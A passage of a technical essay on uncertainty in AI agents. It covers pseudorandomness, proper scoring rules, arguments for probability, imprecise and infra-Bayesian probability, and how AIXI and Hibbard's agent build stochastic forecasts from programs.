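A real agent may have all the information it needs for a definite forecast but too little computing power to use it. Wolpert gives the example of someone who learns the product of two huge primes. The product determines both primes, so standard formal models of knowledge imply that this person knows them. Wolpert calls this absurd, because finding the primes could take an enormous amount of computation.

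A *pseudorandom generator* is designed to create the same difficulty. It is a deterministic program that turns a short random string, called the *seed*, into a much longer sequence of bits. The generator is good if no feasible calculation can distinguish its output from fair coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. No feasible calculation can then correctly predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably more than half the time.

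Suppose an agent observes the output of a good pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed, and knows the program but not the seed. There are 2^128 possible seeds, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An agent with unlimited computing power could test them all against its observations. There would be at most 128 times when it gave a probability of 1/2 or less to the output that came next, and after those its forecasts would be close to certain. An agent that could test a billion billion seeds per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

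The slower agent should therefore forecast 0.5 for every bit, as it would for a fair coin. If it forecast 0.9 for whichever value it thought more likely, it would still be right only about half the time, and its average squared penalty would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41.

Nobody has proved that good generators exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Many generators in ordinary software are not good in this sense, and an observer can predict their future output from a short sample. An agent that treats such output as random misses a pattern it could have found.

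The usual division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty doesn't fit this case well. A few hundred bits of output would normally determine the seed, so the agent does not lack information and more observations would not help it, though a faster computer might. A claim that some uncertainty is irreducible should therefore specify the agent's computing power as well as the observations it can make.

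Pseudorandomness also weakens Hibbard's requirement that an agent have a private source of *truly* random values. If an agent uses a good pseudorandom generator with a secret random seed, an opponent with limited computing power will not do noticeably better than chance at matching pennies, even if it has a copy of the agent's program. Once the seed is chosen, the agent is deterministic, so an opponent that obtains the seed will win every game.

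Limited computation also gives an agent a practical reason to include chance in its individual hypotheses. Suppose the agent is predicting the output of a pseudorandom generator. The hypothesis "this is a generator with some unknown seed" is true, and deterministic apart from the seed, but the agent doesn't have enough computation to work out what it implies about the next bit. The agent can get its best available forecast, with almost no computation, from the false hypothesis "this is a fair coin."

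## Why probabilities rather than single forecasts or lists of possibilities

Hibbard's argument omits two alternatives to probabilities: a single best guess and a list of possible observations. Both have serious drawbacks, but the standard arguments for probabilities rest on assumptions that some researchers reject. They would replace the agent's single distribution with a set of distributions.

### After the first surprise

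Suppose the delivery robot has to pass a door that the caretaker locks on 70% of evenings, with no pattern the robot can detect. Its best deterministic model predicts "locked" every evening. This model has a 0.7^10, or about 3%, chance of being right ten evenings in a row. The first time the door is unlocked, the model assigns probability 0 to the robot's history, and equation 2.1 is undefined from then on.

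If the robot kept predicting "locked", it couldn't use equation 2.1 to compare models. A model that was wrong on one of 1,000 evenings and a model that was wrong on 500 of them would both give the history probability 0.

Giving deterministic models an error rate lets the robot compare them by how many errors they have made, but it also makes them stochastic. Suppose the robot assumes that every model has a 0.01 chance of being wrong at each step. With two possible observations, a model that has made k errors in n steps gives the history probability 0.01^k × 0.99^(n−k). The model with one error makes the history 99^499 times as probable as the model with 500 errors does, so the robot can easily choose between them. But each model now forecasts the two observations with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0. If the robot also learns the error rate from experience, it will settle on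 about 0.3 for the rule "always locked", and so forecast "locked" with probability about 0.7.

### Scoring the forecasts

The squared penalty from the lamp example is known as the *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Lower scores are better. A robot that always forecasts 1 for "locked" scores 0 on 70% of evenings and 1 on the other 30%, an average of 0.30. A robot that always forecasts 0.7 averages

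0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

In general, if an event has probability p and the agent forecasts q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent's forecast affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score, as it does here. A forecast of 0 or 1 gives the best expected score only when the true probability is 0 or 1.

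The *logarithmic score*, −ln of the probability that the agent gave to what happened, is also proper. The forecast of 0.7 averages 0.61 on this score, while a forecast of 1 scores infinity the first time it is wrong. The logarithmic scores along a history sum to −ln of the history's probability, so the total becomes infinite at the step where equation 2.1 breaks down.

A defender of single forecasts could object that the result depends on the choice of score. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, always forecasting 1 still averages 0.30, which is better than the 0.42 average for forecasting 0.7.

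The Brier score is preferable because it is connected with decisions. Suppose the robot can fetch a key before it sets out and lose c, or go without the key and lose 1 if the door is locked. If it forecasts "locked" with probability q, it should fetch the key whenever c is less than q. Now suppose c varies from job to job and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

1. If the door turns out to be locked, the robot should have fetched the key. It went without whenever c was above q, and each time it lost 1 − c more than necessary. Averaged over all values of c, this comes to (1 − q)²/2.
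2. If the door turns out to be unlocked, the robot wasted c whenever c was below q, which averages q²/2.
3. Both amounts are half the Brier score.

The robot that always forecasts 1 therefore wastes 0.15 per job on average, and the robot that forecasts 0.7 wastes 0.105. The difference comes from jobs where the key costs more than 0.7, because taking the risk on those jobs costs less on average.

If the penalty for fetching the key were always 0.1, both robots would always fetch it and do equally well. An agent that faces only one kind of decision needs only a single forecast suited to that decision. An agent needs probabilities when it can't tell in advance which risks will be worth taking.

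### What a list leaves out

A list of possible observations is less fragile than a single forecast, but it also fails if something happens that isn't on it. To prevent this, the agent has to include rare events, and then the list rules out almost nothing. If a robot pushes a door, the door may open or stay closed. The same is true if the robot waits, since somebody might come out. The two lists are identical, so they give the robot no reason to push. Experience doesn't help, because the list for pushing is still "open or closed" after the door has opened on 999 of 1,000 pushes.

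The agent could list whole histories instead of single observations. For example, it could rule out every history in which more than ten of the next 100 pushes fail. This would distinguish pushing from waiting, but an eleventh failure is still possible, and after it the agent would have no forecast left.

Hibbard makes a related point about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The rules of a *non-deterministic* Turing machine may allow several next states without giving their probabilities. Hibbard remarks that such a machine is not enough for measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward in many environments, because expected reward is undefined without probabilities. The programs that represent the environments must calculate those probabilities.

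Hibbard's example of a police robot and a gunman about to kill someone shows how much the probabilities can matter. He gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1, based mostly on what happens to the victim. The table compares the robot's two actions by expected value, worst case and best case. The expected values are Hibbard's, and the worst and best cases cover all the outcomes to which he gives a positive probability.

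| Ranking by | Shoot | Don't shoot |
|---|---|---|
| expected value | 0.764 | 0.36 |
| worst possible outcome | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| best possible outcome | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The victim dies with probability 0.08 if the robot shoots and 0.7 if it doesn't. But a robot that knew only the possible outcomes, and compared the worst case of each action, wouldn't shoot. Shooting has a 1% chance of leaving the victim dead and the gunman wounded, which is slightly worse than leaving only the victim dead. If the robot also allowed for the remote possibility that both men die whatever it does, the two actions would have the same worst case.

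### When the worst case is what matters

A list of possibilities is sometimes enough. If the robot's longest possible route takes 40 minutes and its battery lasts 50, it will get back to its charger however likely each route is. This guarantee is valuable where failure would be intolerable, but it can fail if the list leaves out a longer route.

Worst-case planning can also use probabilities. Cohen and Hutter define a "pessimistic" agent that assigns a probability to each of many stochastic models of its environment. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities sum to more than a chosen threshold β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. For example, if β is 0.95 and five models have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01, the agent considers only the first three, whose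 probabilities sum to 0.96.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a suitable class of models and β close enough to 1, the agent will very probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers couldn't specify that event in advance. A human mentor can still cause it when the agent asks for help. The agent's performance also approaches or exceeds the mentor's. However, the calculations are generally intractable.

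The agent needs probabilities to decide which models to plan for, and each model is itself stochastic. If β were 1, the agent would have to plan for every model with nonzero probability. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Bets, plausibilities and preferences

There are three well-known arguments that an agent's numbers should obey the rules of probability. The drawbacks of guesses and lists don't prove this.

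Dutch book arguments use sets of bets that guarantee a loss, called Dutch books. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, somebody believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. They would pay $0.51 for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, and $0.51 for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. Together the bets cost $1.02 and always pay exactly $1, so the buyer is certain to lose $0.02. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) traces the argument to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and credits David Lewis with a version about how beliefs should change over time.

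Lewis's version bears directly on equation 2.1. Take the building where the robot's wheels slip. The first push fails with probability 0.2, and a second push then succeeds with probability 0.8. Suppose the robot accepts these numbers but plans to lower its second forecast to 0.5 if the first push fails. A bookmaker can exploit this plan:

1. The robot pays $0.80 for a bet that pays $1 if the second push succeeds. The bookmaker refunds the price if the first push succeeds.
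2. The robot also pays $0.06 for a bet that pays $0.30 if the first push fails. This is a fair price by its own forecast, since 0.2 × $0.30 = $0.06.
3. If the first push succeeds, the robot gets its $0.80 back and loses $0.06.
4. If the first push fails, the robot wins $0.30 on the side bet, but now considers the main bet worth only $0.50 and sells it back at that price. It loses $0.30 on the main bet and gains $0.24 on the side bet, so it again loses $0.06.

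The most contested assumption of the Dutch book argument is that a degree of belief is a single price at which the agent would either buy or sell a bet. For a bet that pays $1, an agent might instead buy only below $0.40 and sell only above $0.60. If the agent sets suitable pairs of prices, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from it, even though no single probability describes its behaviour.

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published an argument that doesn't mention bets. He assumed that the plausibility of a statement, given some evidence, is a single number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A, through some function F. Since "(A and B) and C" means the same as "A and (B and C)", F must satisfy

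F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is also smooth and increasing, a suitable change of scale turns it into multiplication. The probability of a longer history is then the probability of the shorter one times the forecast for the next observation, which is equation 2.1 rearranged. A similar assumption about "not A" makes the plausibilities of A and "not A" add to 1.

Critics mostly reject Cox's assumption that a single number can measure plausibility. It implies that any two statements can be compared, so the robot must consider rain tomorrow more, less or equally plausible compared with the storeroom being locked. The proof also requires many different plausibility values, and Joseph Halpern constructed a finite counterexample in which this requirement isn't met.

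John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. As Hibbard explains, they made four assumptions:

- *Completeness:* the agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity:* if it likes M at least as much as L, and L at least as much as K, then it likes M at least as much as K.
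- *Continuity:* if L lies between K and M in its preferences, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- *Independence:* if it prefers M to L, it still prefers M when both have the same chance of being replaced by K.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some *utility*. The theorem takes probabilities as given, so by itself it can't show that an uncertain agent should have them. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but he needed an assumption similar to independence, the most disputed of the four.

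Hibbard thinks that an agent needs only completeness and transitivity to choose. Once the agent has a utility for each outcome, he extends its ranking to lotteries by taking expected values, and continuity and independence follow. But an agent could also extend the ranking by comparing the worst outcome in each lottery. That ranking is also complete and transitive, but it violates independence, because mixing the same terrible outcome into two lotteries makes them equally bad. The choice between probabilities and a list of possibilities therefore depends on independence, or on some other reason to care how likely the worst outcome is.

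### Ellsberg's urns

Many people object to expressing ignorance as a precise probability. A robot that knows nothing about a building's doors might assign a probability of 0.5 that the first door it pushes is locked, which is the same probability it would assign after testing 10,000 doors and finding half of them locked.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the objection with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People value a bet that pays $100 for drawing red from the first urn about as much as the same bet on black. They also value the two bets equally for the second urn, but usually less than those on the first.

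No single distribution can explain the lower price. If the probability of red in the unknown urn is q, the bet on red is worth 100q dollars and the bet on black is worth 100(1 − q). These always add up to $100, so the two bets can't both be worth less than $50.

In *imprecise probability*, a *credal set* of distributions replaces the single distribution. Kosoy's rule is to find each action's expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for it, then choose the action for which this reward is highest. Suppose the set contains every probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6. Bets on red and black are then each worth $40, because the worst case for red is a 0.4 probability of red and the worst case for black is a 0.6 probability of red. For the known urn, the set contains only 0.5, so either bet is worth $50.

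Ellsberg's experiment is evidence about how people choose, which doesn't settle how an agent should choose. An agent with this credal set would refuse to pay $45 for the bet on red, and would also refuse to pay $45 for the bet on black if it were offered separately. Buying both would cost $90 and pay $100 for certain, so by refusing both the agent gives up a certain gain of $10. It would accept the two bets as a package, so it can avoid this mistake only by considering its decisions together. The philosopher Adam Elga has made a similar argument against imprecise beliefs.

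The agent can also remove the unknown urn's disadvantage by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. It then wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth $50 again. Kosoy points out that randomising can help an agent that plans for the worst case, whereas a Bayesian agent (one with a single distribution, which it updates by equation 2.1) always has a deterministic choice that is at least as good as randomising.

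### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making with sets of distributions. Their main motive is that an agent's hypotheses may all be false, a problem that *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* addresses.

Suppose a robot considers only two hypotheses: a door opens on 80% of days, or it opens on 30%. The rate is 80% for 1,000 days and then falls permanently to 30%. The robot needs about 917 more days to outweigh the earlier evidence, and for most of that time it confidently forecasts 80%. A Bayesian can add the hypothesis that the rate sometimes changes. But Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, doubt that adding hypotheses can fully solve the problem, because a family of models that included an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large.

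In their framework, a model assigns a set of distributions to each action. At every step the environment may use any distribution in the set, and which one it uses can depend on everything that has happened so far. A household robot could model the objects it moves with ordinary probabilities, but use a wider set for the people around it, who may react to its earlier behaviour in ways it can't predict. The robot with the unreliable door could use the hypothesis that the chance of opening is always between 0.3 and 0.8. This is less informative than either of its original hypotheses, but it stays true when the rate changes.

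Such an agent can still learn even though it plans for the worst case. Several models may be true of the same environment, since a chance between 0.7 and 0.8 is also between 0.3 and 0.8. Appel and Kosoy show that an agent with low regret against every model will, on average, do at least about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees. However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

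Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating one. Suppose someone draws a ball from each of Ellsberg's urns, and an agent can pay $45 for a bet that pays $100 if the ball from the *known* urn is red. The bet is worth $50, so the agent plans to accept. Before paying, it learns whether the two balls have the same colour.

1. Let q be the probability of red in the unknown urn, which may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If the colours match, Bayes' rule makes the probability that the known urn's ball is red equal to q. The worst case is now 0.4, so the bet is worth only $40 and the agent refuses it.
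2. If the colours differ, the probability is 1 − q. The worst case is again 0.4 and the agent refuses.
3. The agent therefore refuses the bet whatever it hears, although it wanted to accept before it heard anything.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this reversal by keeping a record of what the agent's plan would have earned if it had observed something else. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes each member of the set as a scaled probability distribution together with an *offset*, a number that stores this value. When the colours match, the agent compares two complete plans. Accepting the bet after either announcement earns $5 on average for every q. Accepting only when the colours differ earns 50(1 − q) − 22.5 dollars, which is −$2.50 in the worst case. The agent therefore still accepts,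 but staying consistent in this way makes its choice depend on an announcement that it knows nobody made.

Infra-Bayesian updating is the same as Bayesian updating when the set contains only one distribution and there is no such record to keep. Sets like these generalise credal sets, which generalise ordinary distributions, according to *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab.

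Aryal and colleagues compared the two approaches on simple simulated problems. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying option also carries a chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse of the safe and risky cases. The table gives the median regret, the shortfall relative to an agent that knows the true world.

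| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's initial probability of risk | Bayesian regret | Infra-Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better only when the Bayesian agent's initial belief was badly wrong, and it did much worse when the world was usually safe. These results are a good reason to plan for the worst case when mistakes would do serious harm and one suspects that one's probabilities are wildly overconfident. They don't show that a Bayesian agent with reasonable initial beliefs would be at a disadvantage. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that in another of their tests, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same option as the infra-Bayesian agent.

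### Probability that a model leaves unassigned

Sets of distributions also appear in the theory of AIXI, whose environment model is a semimeasure because some of its programs stop producing output. Suppose such a model gives observation 1 probability 0.5 and observation 0 probability 0.4, leaving 0.1 unassigned. One can read the missing 0.1 as the chance that the interaction ends, or the agent's "death". Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that reading it as total ignorance about what comes next is equally natural. On that reading, the probability of observation 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.6.

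If observation 1 is worth 1 and observation 0 is worth 0, the worst distribution in this set gives an expected value of 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter show that such worst-case values match AIXI's usual values when rewards can be zero but never negative, because the worst possible continuation is zero reward forever.

They add, however, that reading the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of the same work, favours dividing the missing probability among the observations in proportion to the probabilities they already have. In this example, that gives observation 1 a probability of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The essay also points out that dividing it this way lets the model learn some predictable parts of a partly hostile sequence that it otherwise fails to learn.

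A reader of the essay defended some pessimism, arguing that an agent can't steer what it can't predict, so results will probably be worse where it can't predict than where it has control. This is a good reason to expect below-average results, but an agent can express that expectation with an ordinary probability distribution.

### One distribution or many

Bayesians can answer the complaint that 0.5 looks the same with or without evidence by pointing out that the two robots would react differently to the next door. Suppose each robot starts by treating every possible rate of unlocked doors as equally likely. After finding s of n doors unlocked, its forecast for the next door is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If that door is unlocked, the inexperienced robot's forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while the forecast of the robot that has tested 10,000 doors rises only to 0.50005. A robot's distribution over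 rates therefore reflects how much it knows, which its next forecast alone does not show.

Using a distribution over rates still requires choosing one, and treating all rates as equally likely is itself a choice. But a credal set has the same problem. It is hard to see why the limits for Ellsberg's unknown urn should be 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.39 and 0.61, and an agent that is unsure of one exact number now has to supply two. Making the set as large as possible doesn't help. If, for every possible rate, the set includes a distribution that is certain of that rate, no number of observations will narrow the range of forecasts.

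For a single decision, an agent that plans for the worst case usually acts like a Bayesian with a particular distribution. It prices the bet on red as if the probability of red were 0.4, and the bet on black as if the probability of red were 0.6. The two approaches differ mainly in whether an agent's probabilities may change with the decision it faces. A single distribution seems the better default, because it makes decisions consistent without the added complexity of a set of distributions. A set is more attractive where other agents may react to the agent's choices, or where one overconfident forecast could be disastrous.

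Neither approach brings back deterministic forecasts. A single distribution is a credal set with one member. At the other extreme, a list of possible observations is equivalent to the set of *all* distributions over that list, since both have the same worst case. Most useful models lie between these extremes, where an agent knows more than that the outcome will be red or black, but not enough to predict red with certainty. Someone who accepts the case for imprecise probability should therefore amend Hibbard's conclusion only slightly, to say that the agent's model must give probabilities for its observations or at least limits on them.

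## Stochastic models built from deterministic programs

Hibbard argues that his conclusion holds even for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI considers only deterministic programs, but its model is a distribution over them. Weighting them lets deterministic hypotheses produce uncertain forecasts.

### A weighted sum of programs

Hibbard describes AIXI's model using a *universal* machine U, which can run any program. For each program q and each sequence of actions, U produces exactly one sequence of observations. The model gives a history h the probability

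ρ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|)

where |q| is the length of q in bits, and the sum runs over every program that outputs the observations in h when it receives the actions in h. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much. No program may be the beginning of another program, which keeps the total weight of all programs at 1 or less.

Suppose only three programs reproduce the delivery robot's history, with lengths of 3, 4 and 4 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. If the robot now pushes a door, the 3-bit program and one 4-bit program output "open", and the other 4-bit program outputs "closed". The two extended histories have probabilities 3/16 and 1/16, so equation 2.1 gives a forecast of 0.75 for "open". Each program produces one definite output, so the forecast lies between 0 and 1 only because the programs' outputs differ.

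If the door stays closed, that rules out two of the programs, and the third determines the next forecast. An agent with deterministic hypotheses learns only by eliminating them, since the remaining programs keep the same relative weights.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, justify the weights by treating 0 and 1 as equally likely at each bit of a program, and show how the weights depend on the code. Suppose a box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit separates fruit from vegetables and a second bit separates the two fruits, the carrot gets probability 1/2. If each item has its own letter in a three-letter alphabet, the carrot gets 1/3. AIXI's early forecasts depend on the choice of machine in the same way.

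Sunehag and Hutter also derive AIXI's method of prediction from requirements on an agent's behaviour. If the agent's choices must be consistent, it must have probabilistic beliefs over some set of alternatives. A separate requirement of computability makes those alternatives programs. As in the robot's forecast of 0.75, the probabilities are in the agent's beliefs, not in the programs.

### Fair coin flips

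Suppose AIXI watches somebody toss a fair coin. Programs such as "always heads" soon fail. After 100 flips with no pattern, any program that still matches them must store the flips in some form, which takes about 100 bits plus a few instructions. To predict the next flip, the program must store that flip as well. For every program that stores it as heads, another of the same length stores it as tails. The two programs have equal weight, so AIXI gives each outcome a probability of one half.

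This argument is only approximate, because some surviving programs don't store the next flip. One might store the first 100 flips and then output 0 for ever. Another would store the same flips and then output 1 for ever, but this program might be slightly longer on a particular machine.

Hutter gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose the true environment is stochastic and has computable probabilities μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that calculates them. At each step, take the squared differences between AIXI's probabilities and the true ones. Their expected total, over however many steps, is less than

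ln 2 × K(μ)

plus a constant. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total is at most about 69 plus the constant, even after a trillion steps, so AIXI's forecasts must converge to the true probabilities. This is remarkable because any particular program that predicts every flip will eventually be wrong, with probability 1. Longer programs take its place, and their weighted sum gets closer to one half although none of them is true.

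The guarantee applies only to the actions the agent takes. If the robot never pushes the storeroom door, Hutter's theorem doesn't cover the robot's forecast of what would happen if it did.

### Real chance or ignorance

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter first considers an agent that knows its deterministic environment. He then replaces this environment with a probability distribution μ(q) over deterministic environments q. The distribution can represent real chance, ignorance of the true environment, or both.

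A distribution over *deterministic* environments can describe real chance if each one fixes in advance which pushes will slip. In the building where the robot's wheels slip on one push in five, two pushes give four such environments:

| First push | Second push | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0.64 |
| works | slips | 0.16 |
| slips | works | 0.16 |
| slips | slips | 0.04 |

The forecast for the first push is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. If that push slips, only the last two rows remain, and the forecast for the second push is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. Independent slips would give the same two forecasts. The robot would also calculate the same expected reward for any plan, because it uses the same weights whether they represent chance or ignorance.

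*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes stochastic environments as lying "in the convex hull" of deterministic environments. This means that each stochastic environment is a weighted average of deterministic ones, just as every number between 1 and 2 is a weighted average of 1 and 2.

### Two constructions of the same models

Modelling the wheels deterministically required a separate environment for every pattern of slips. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that, in one important setting, giving AIXI stochastic hypotheses instead would produce the same set of models.

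Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin each gave a way to assign probabilities to sequences of bits. Solomonoff's method feeds fair coin flips into a universal machine as its program, and the probability of a sequence is the chance that the machine's output begins with it. Levin's method takes a weighted average of all stochastic models whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below with a rising series of estimates. This class is very large, and every model in it gets a positive weight.

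The two methods are more alike than they seem, because the machine can use part of its program as a source of chance:

1. A deterministic machine can imitate a biased coin if it receives fair coin flips. For a bias of 0.8, it reads the flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if the number is below 0.8. It needs two flips on average to decide. More generally, every model in Levin's class describes the output of some machine T fed with fair coin flips.
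2. A program for the universal machine consists of a code that selects T, followed by the input for T.
3. Suppose the code for T has c bits. Adding up the weights of all programs that begin with this code and produce a sequence x gives 2^(−c) times the probability that T's output begins with x.
4. Adding up these totals for all machines T gives a weighted average of stochastic models, which is Levin's construction.
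5. Conversely, for any weights that Levin's method allows, it is possible to design a universal machine whose codes for each T have the required total weight.

Solomonoff's method, which gives one model for each universal machine, can therefore produce the same set of models as Levin's method, with a trivial exception for the empty sequence. Researchers previously knew only that any two such models agree to within a constant factor.

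The theorem makes the mixtures equivalent, not the individual hypotheses in them. Only a sum over many deterministic programs can reproduce the probabilities of a biased coin. Different universal machines can still give different models, so someone who chooses Levin's weights first may need a different machine from the one they had in mind to get the matching Solomonoff model.

Wood and colleagues also identify a larger class of models that the equivalence does not cover. A *universally dominant* model gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any given model in Levin's class gives it. The fraction depends on the model in Levin's class but not on the sequence. Every Solomonoff model has this property, but so do some models that neither construction can produce. Hutter's guarantee of convergence requires only universal dominance.

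Wood and colleagues consider sequences without actions, whereas AIXI's environment responds to its actions. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) defines a mixture of stochastic environments for this case and calls it analogous to Solomonoff's. But results about sequences don't always carry over to interactive environments. A joint model of actions and percepts can reproduce an interactive environment's percept probabilities, but Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this fails if a computer must also be able to approximate the joint model from below. The exact identity may therefore not hold for AIXI, although the argument from disagreement among programs doesn't depend on it.

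### Programs that stop answering

AIXI's model is only a semimeasure because some programs reproduce the history and then stop, or run forever without producing another output. Such a program contributes to ρ(h) but not to the probability of any longer history, so the probabilities of h followed by each possible next observation add up to less than ρ(h).

In the example of the robot's door, suppose that the 4-bit program that output "open" instead keeps running without producing an output. The three programs have a total weight of 1/4, of which "open" has 1/8 and "closed" has 1/16. Relative to that total, "open" has probability 0.5 and "closed" has 0.25, which leaves 0.25 missing. Equation 2.1 doesn't show the missing 0.25 because it divides only by the weight of the programs that produced an output, giving forecasts of 2/3 for "open" and 1/3 for "closed".

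Hutter points out that the gap may also depend on the agent's action. For example, a program might produce an output if the robot waits but get stuck before producing one if the robot pushes.

These gaps occur with every universal machine. For any program that produces n outputs, there is another that runs it and stops after the nth. Wood and colleagues use this construction to prove that a Solomonoff model is missing some probability after every sequence. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines a model that leaves out all programs that eventually stop answering. But no general procedure can identify these programs, since that would require solving the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

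Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions. They prove that this kind of death has the same expected reward as entering a state where the agent receives a reward of 0 forever.

The size of the other rewards then matters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it can expect any reward by surviving. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death the best outcome, and the same agent seeks it. With an ordinary probability distribution, this subtraction would not change the agent's choices. An agent that filled the gap with equation 2.1 would not have this problem, but it would give no weight to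 the possibility of its observations ending.

Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety the longer it survives. Suppose it initially considers two hypotheses equally likely. They differ only in its chance of dying at each step, which is 1% under one and zero under the other. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.99, and it can never observe its own death, the only event that would favour that hypothesis. After 1,000 steps, the odds are about 1 to 23,000, even if the dangerous hypothesis is true.

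The agent may still believe that *other* actions would kill it. In an example from the same paper, one action is safe and the other is to jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence that jumping would be harmless.

Interpreting the missing probability as a chance of death fits environments that can end the interaction. It is less convincing as a description of AIXI's initial beliefs, because the probability would be missing even if every real environment were safe. Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance.

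### Choosing one stochastic program

Hibbard avoids the gaps by using *finite stochastic loop programs*, which have a fixed amount of memory and set a limit on each loop's repetitions before it starts. They therefore always produce another observation. They can also draw random numbers.

His agent doesn't average these programs. It picks the one that best explains the history:

λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

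Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations in h, given the actions in h, and "argmax" means the program q for which the product is largest. The product increases with how well the program fits the history and decreases with each extra bit in the program.

The two small programs from Hibbard's earlier example show how strong this penalty is. The program with two hidden states gave the history (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1) a probability of 0.224, while the program that ignores actions gave it 0.128. The first probability is 1.75 times the second, but one extra bit of length halves a program's score, so the two-state program scores higher only if it is no longer than the simpler program. An agent needs more than three observations to justify even a small amount of hidden structure.

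Hibbard proves that an agent can find λ(h) in a finite time (Proposition 4.1):

1. One possible program is a lookup table that plays back the observations in h. Let its length be n bits. It gives h a probability of 1, so its score is 2^(−n).
2. A program longer than n bits scores less than 2^(−n), even if it also gives h a probability of 1. It therefore can't be the best.
3. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. Each of them finishes every step, so the agent can calculate all their scores and pick the highest.

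AIXI cannot use this shortcut because it needs the total weight of infinitely many programs and has no way to determine which of them will ever produce an output. But Hibbard's search is impractical too. For a table of 150 bits, it would have to check about 3 × 10^45 bit strings, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the history.

Picking a single program also discards the uncertainty about which program is right. Suppose two deterministic programs fit the history, one outputs "open" and the other "closed", and the first has four times the score. Averaging their predictions, weighted by score, gives "open" a probability of 0.8. Hibbard's agent picks the first program and forecasts "open" with certainty. After a surprise it can choose again, since it compares programs on the whole history each time.

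AIXI's hypotheses can all be deterministic because its forecast combines many of them. Hibbard's agent uses only one hypothesis at a time, so it can make an uncertain forecast only if that hypothesis is stochastic. Hibbard also mentions an alternative that sums P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|) over all stochastic programs q. This sum has infinitely many terms, but an agent could approximate it to any desired accuracy in finite time.

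### Memorising or modelling chance

A lookup table fits every history perfectly, but it gets longer as the history grows, so Hibbard's agent can pick a stochastic program instead.

Consider a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. We can compare programs by their *cost* in bits, which is the length of the program plus −log2 of the probability it gives to the history. The program with the lowest cost has the highest score. A table needs one bit for each flip, so its cost rises by 1 per flip. A program that models the coin stays the same length, but its cost rises by −log2 0.8 = 0.322 for every head and −log2 0.2 = 2.322 for every tail. The average is

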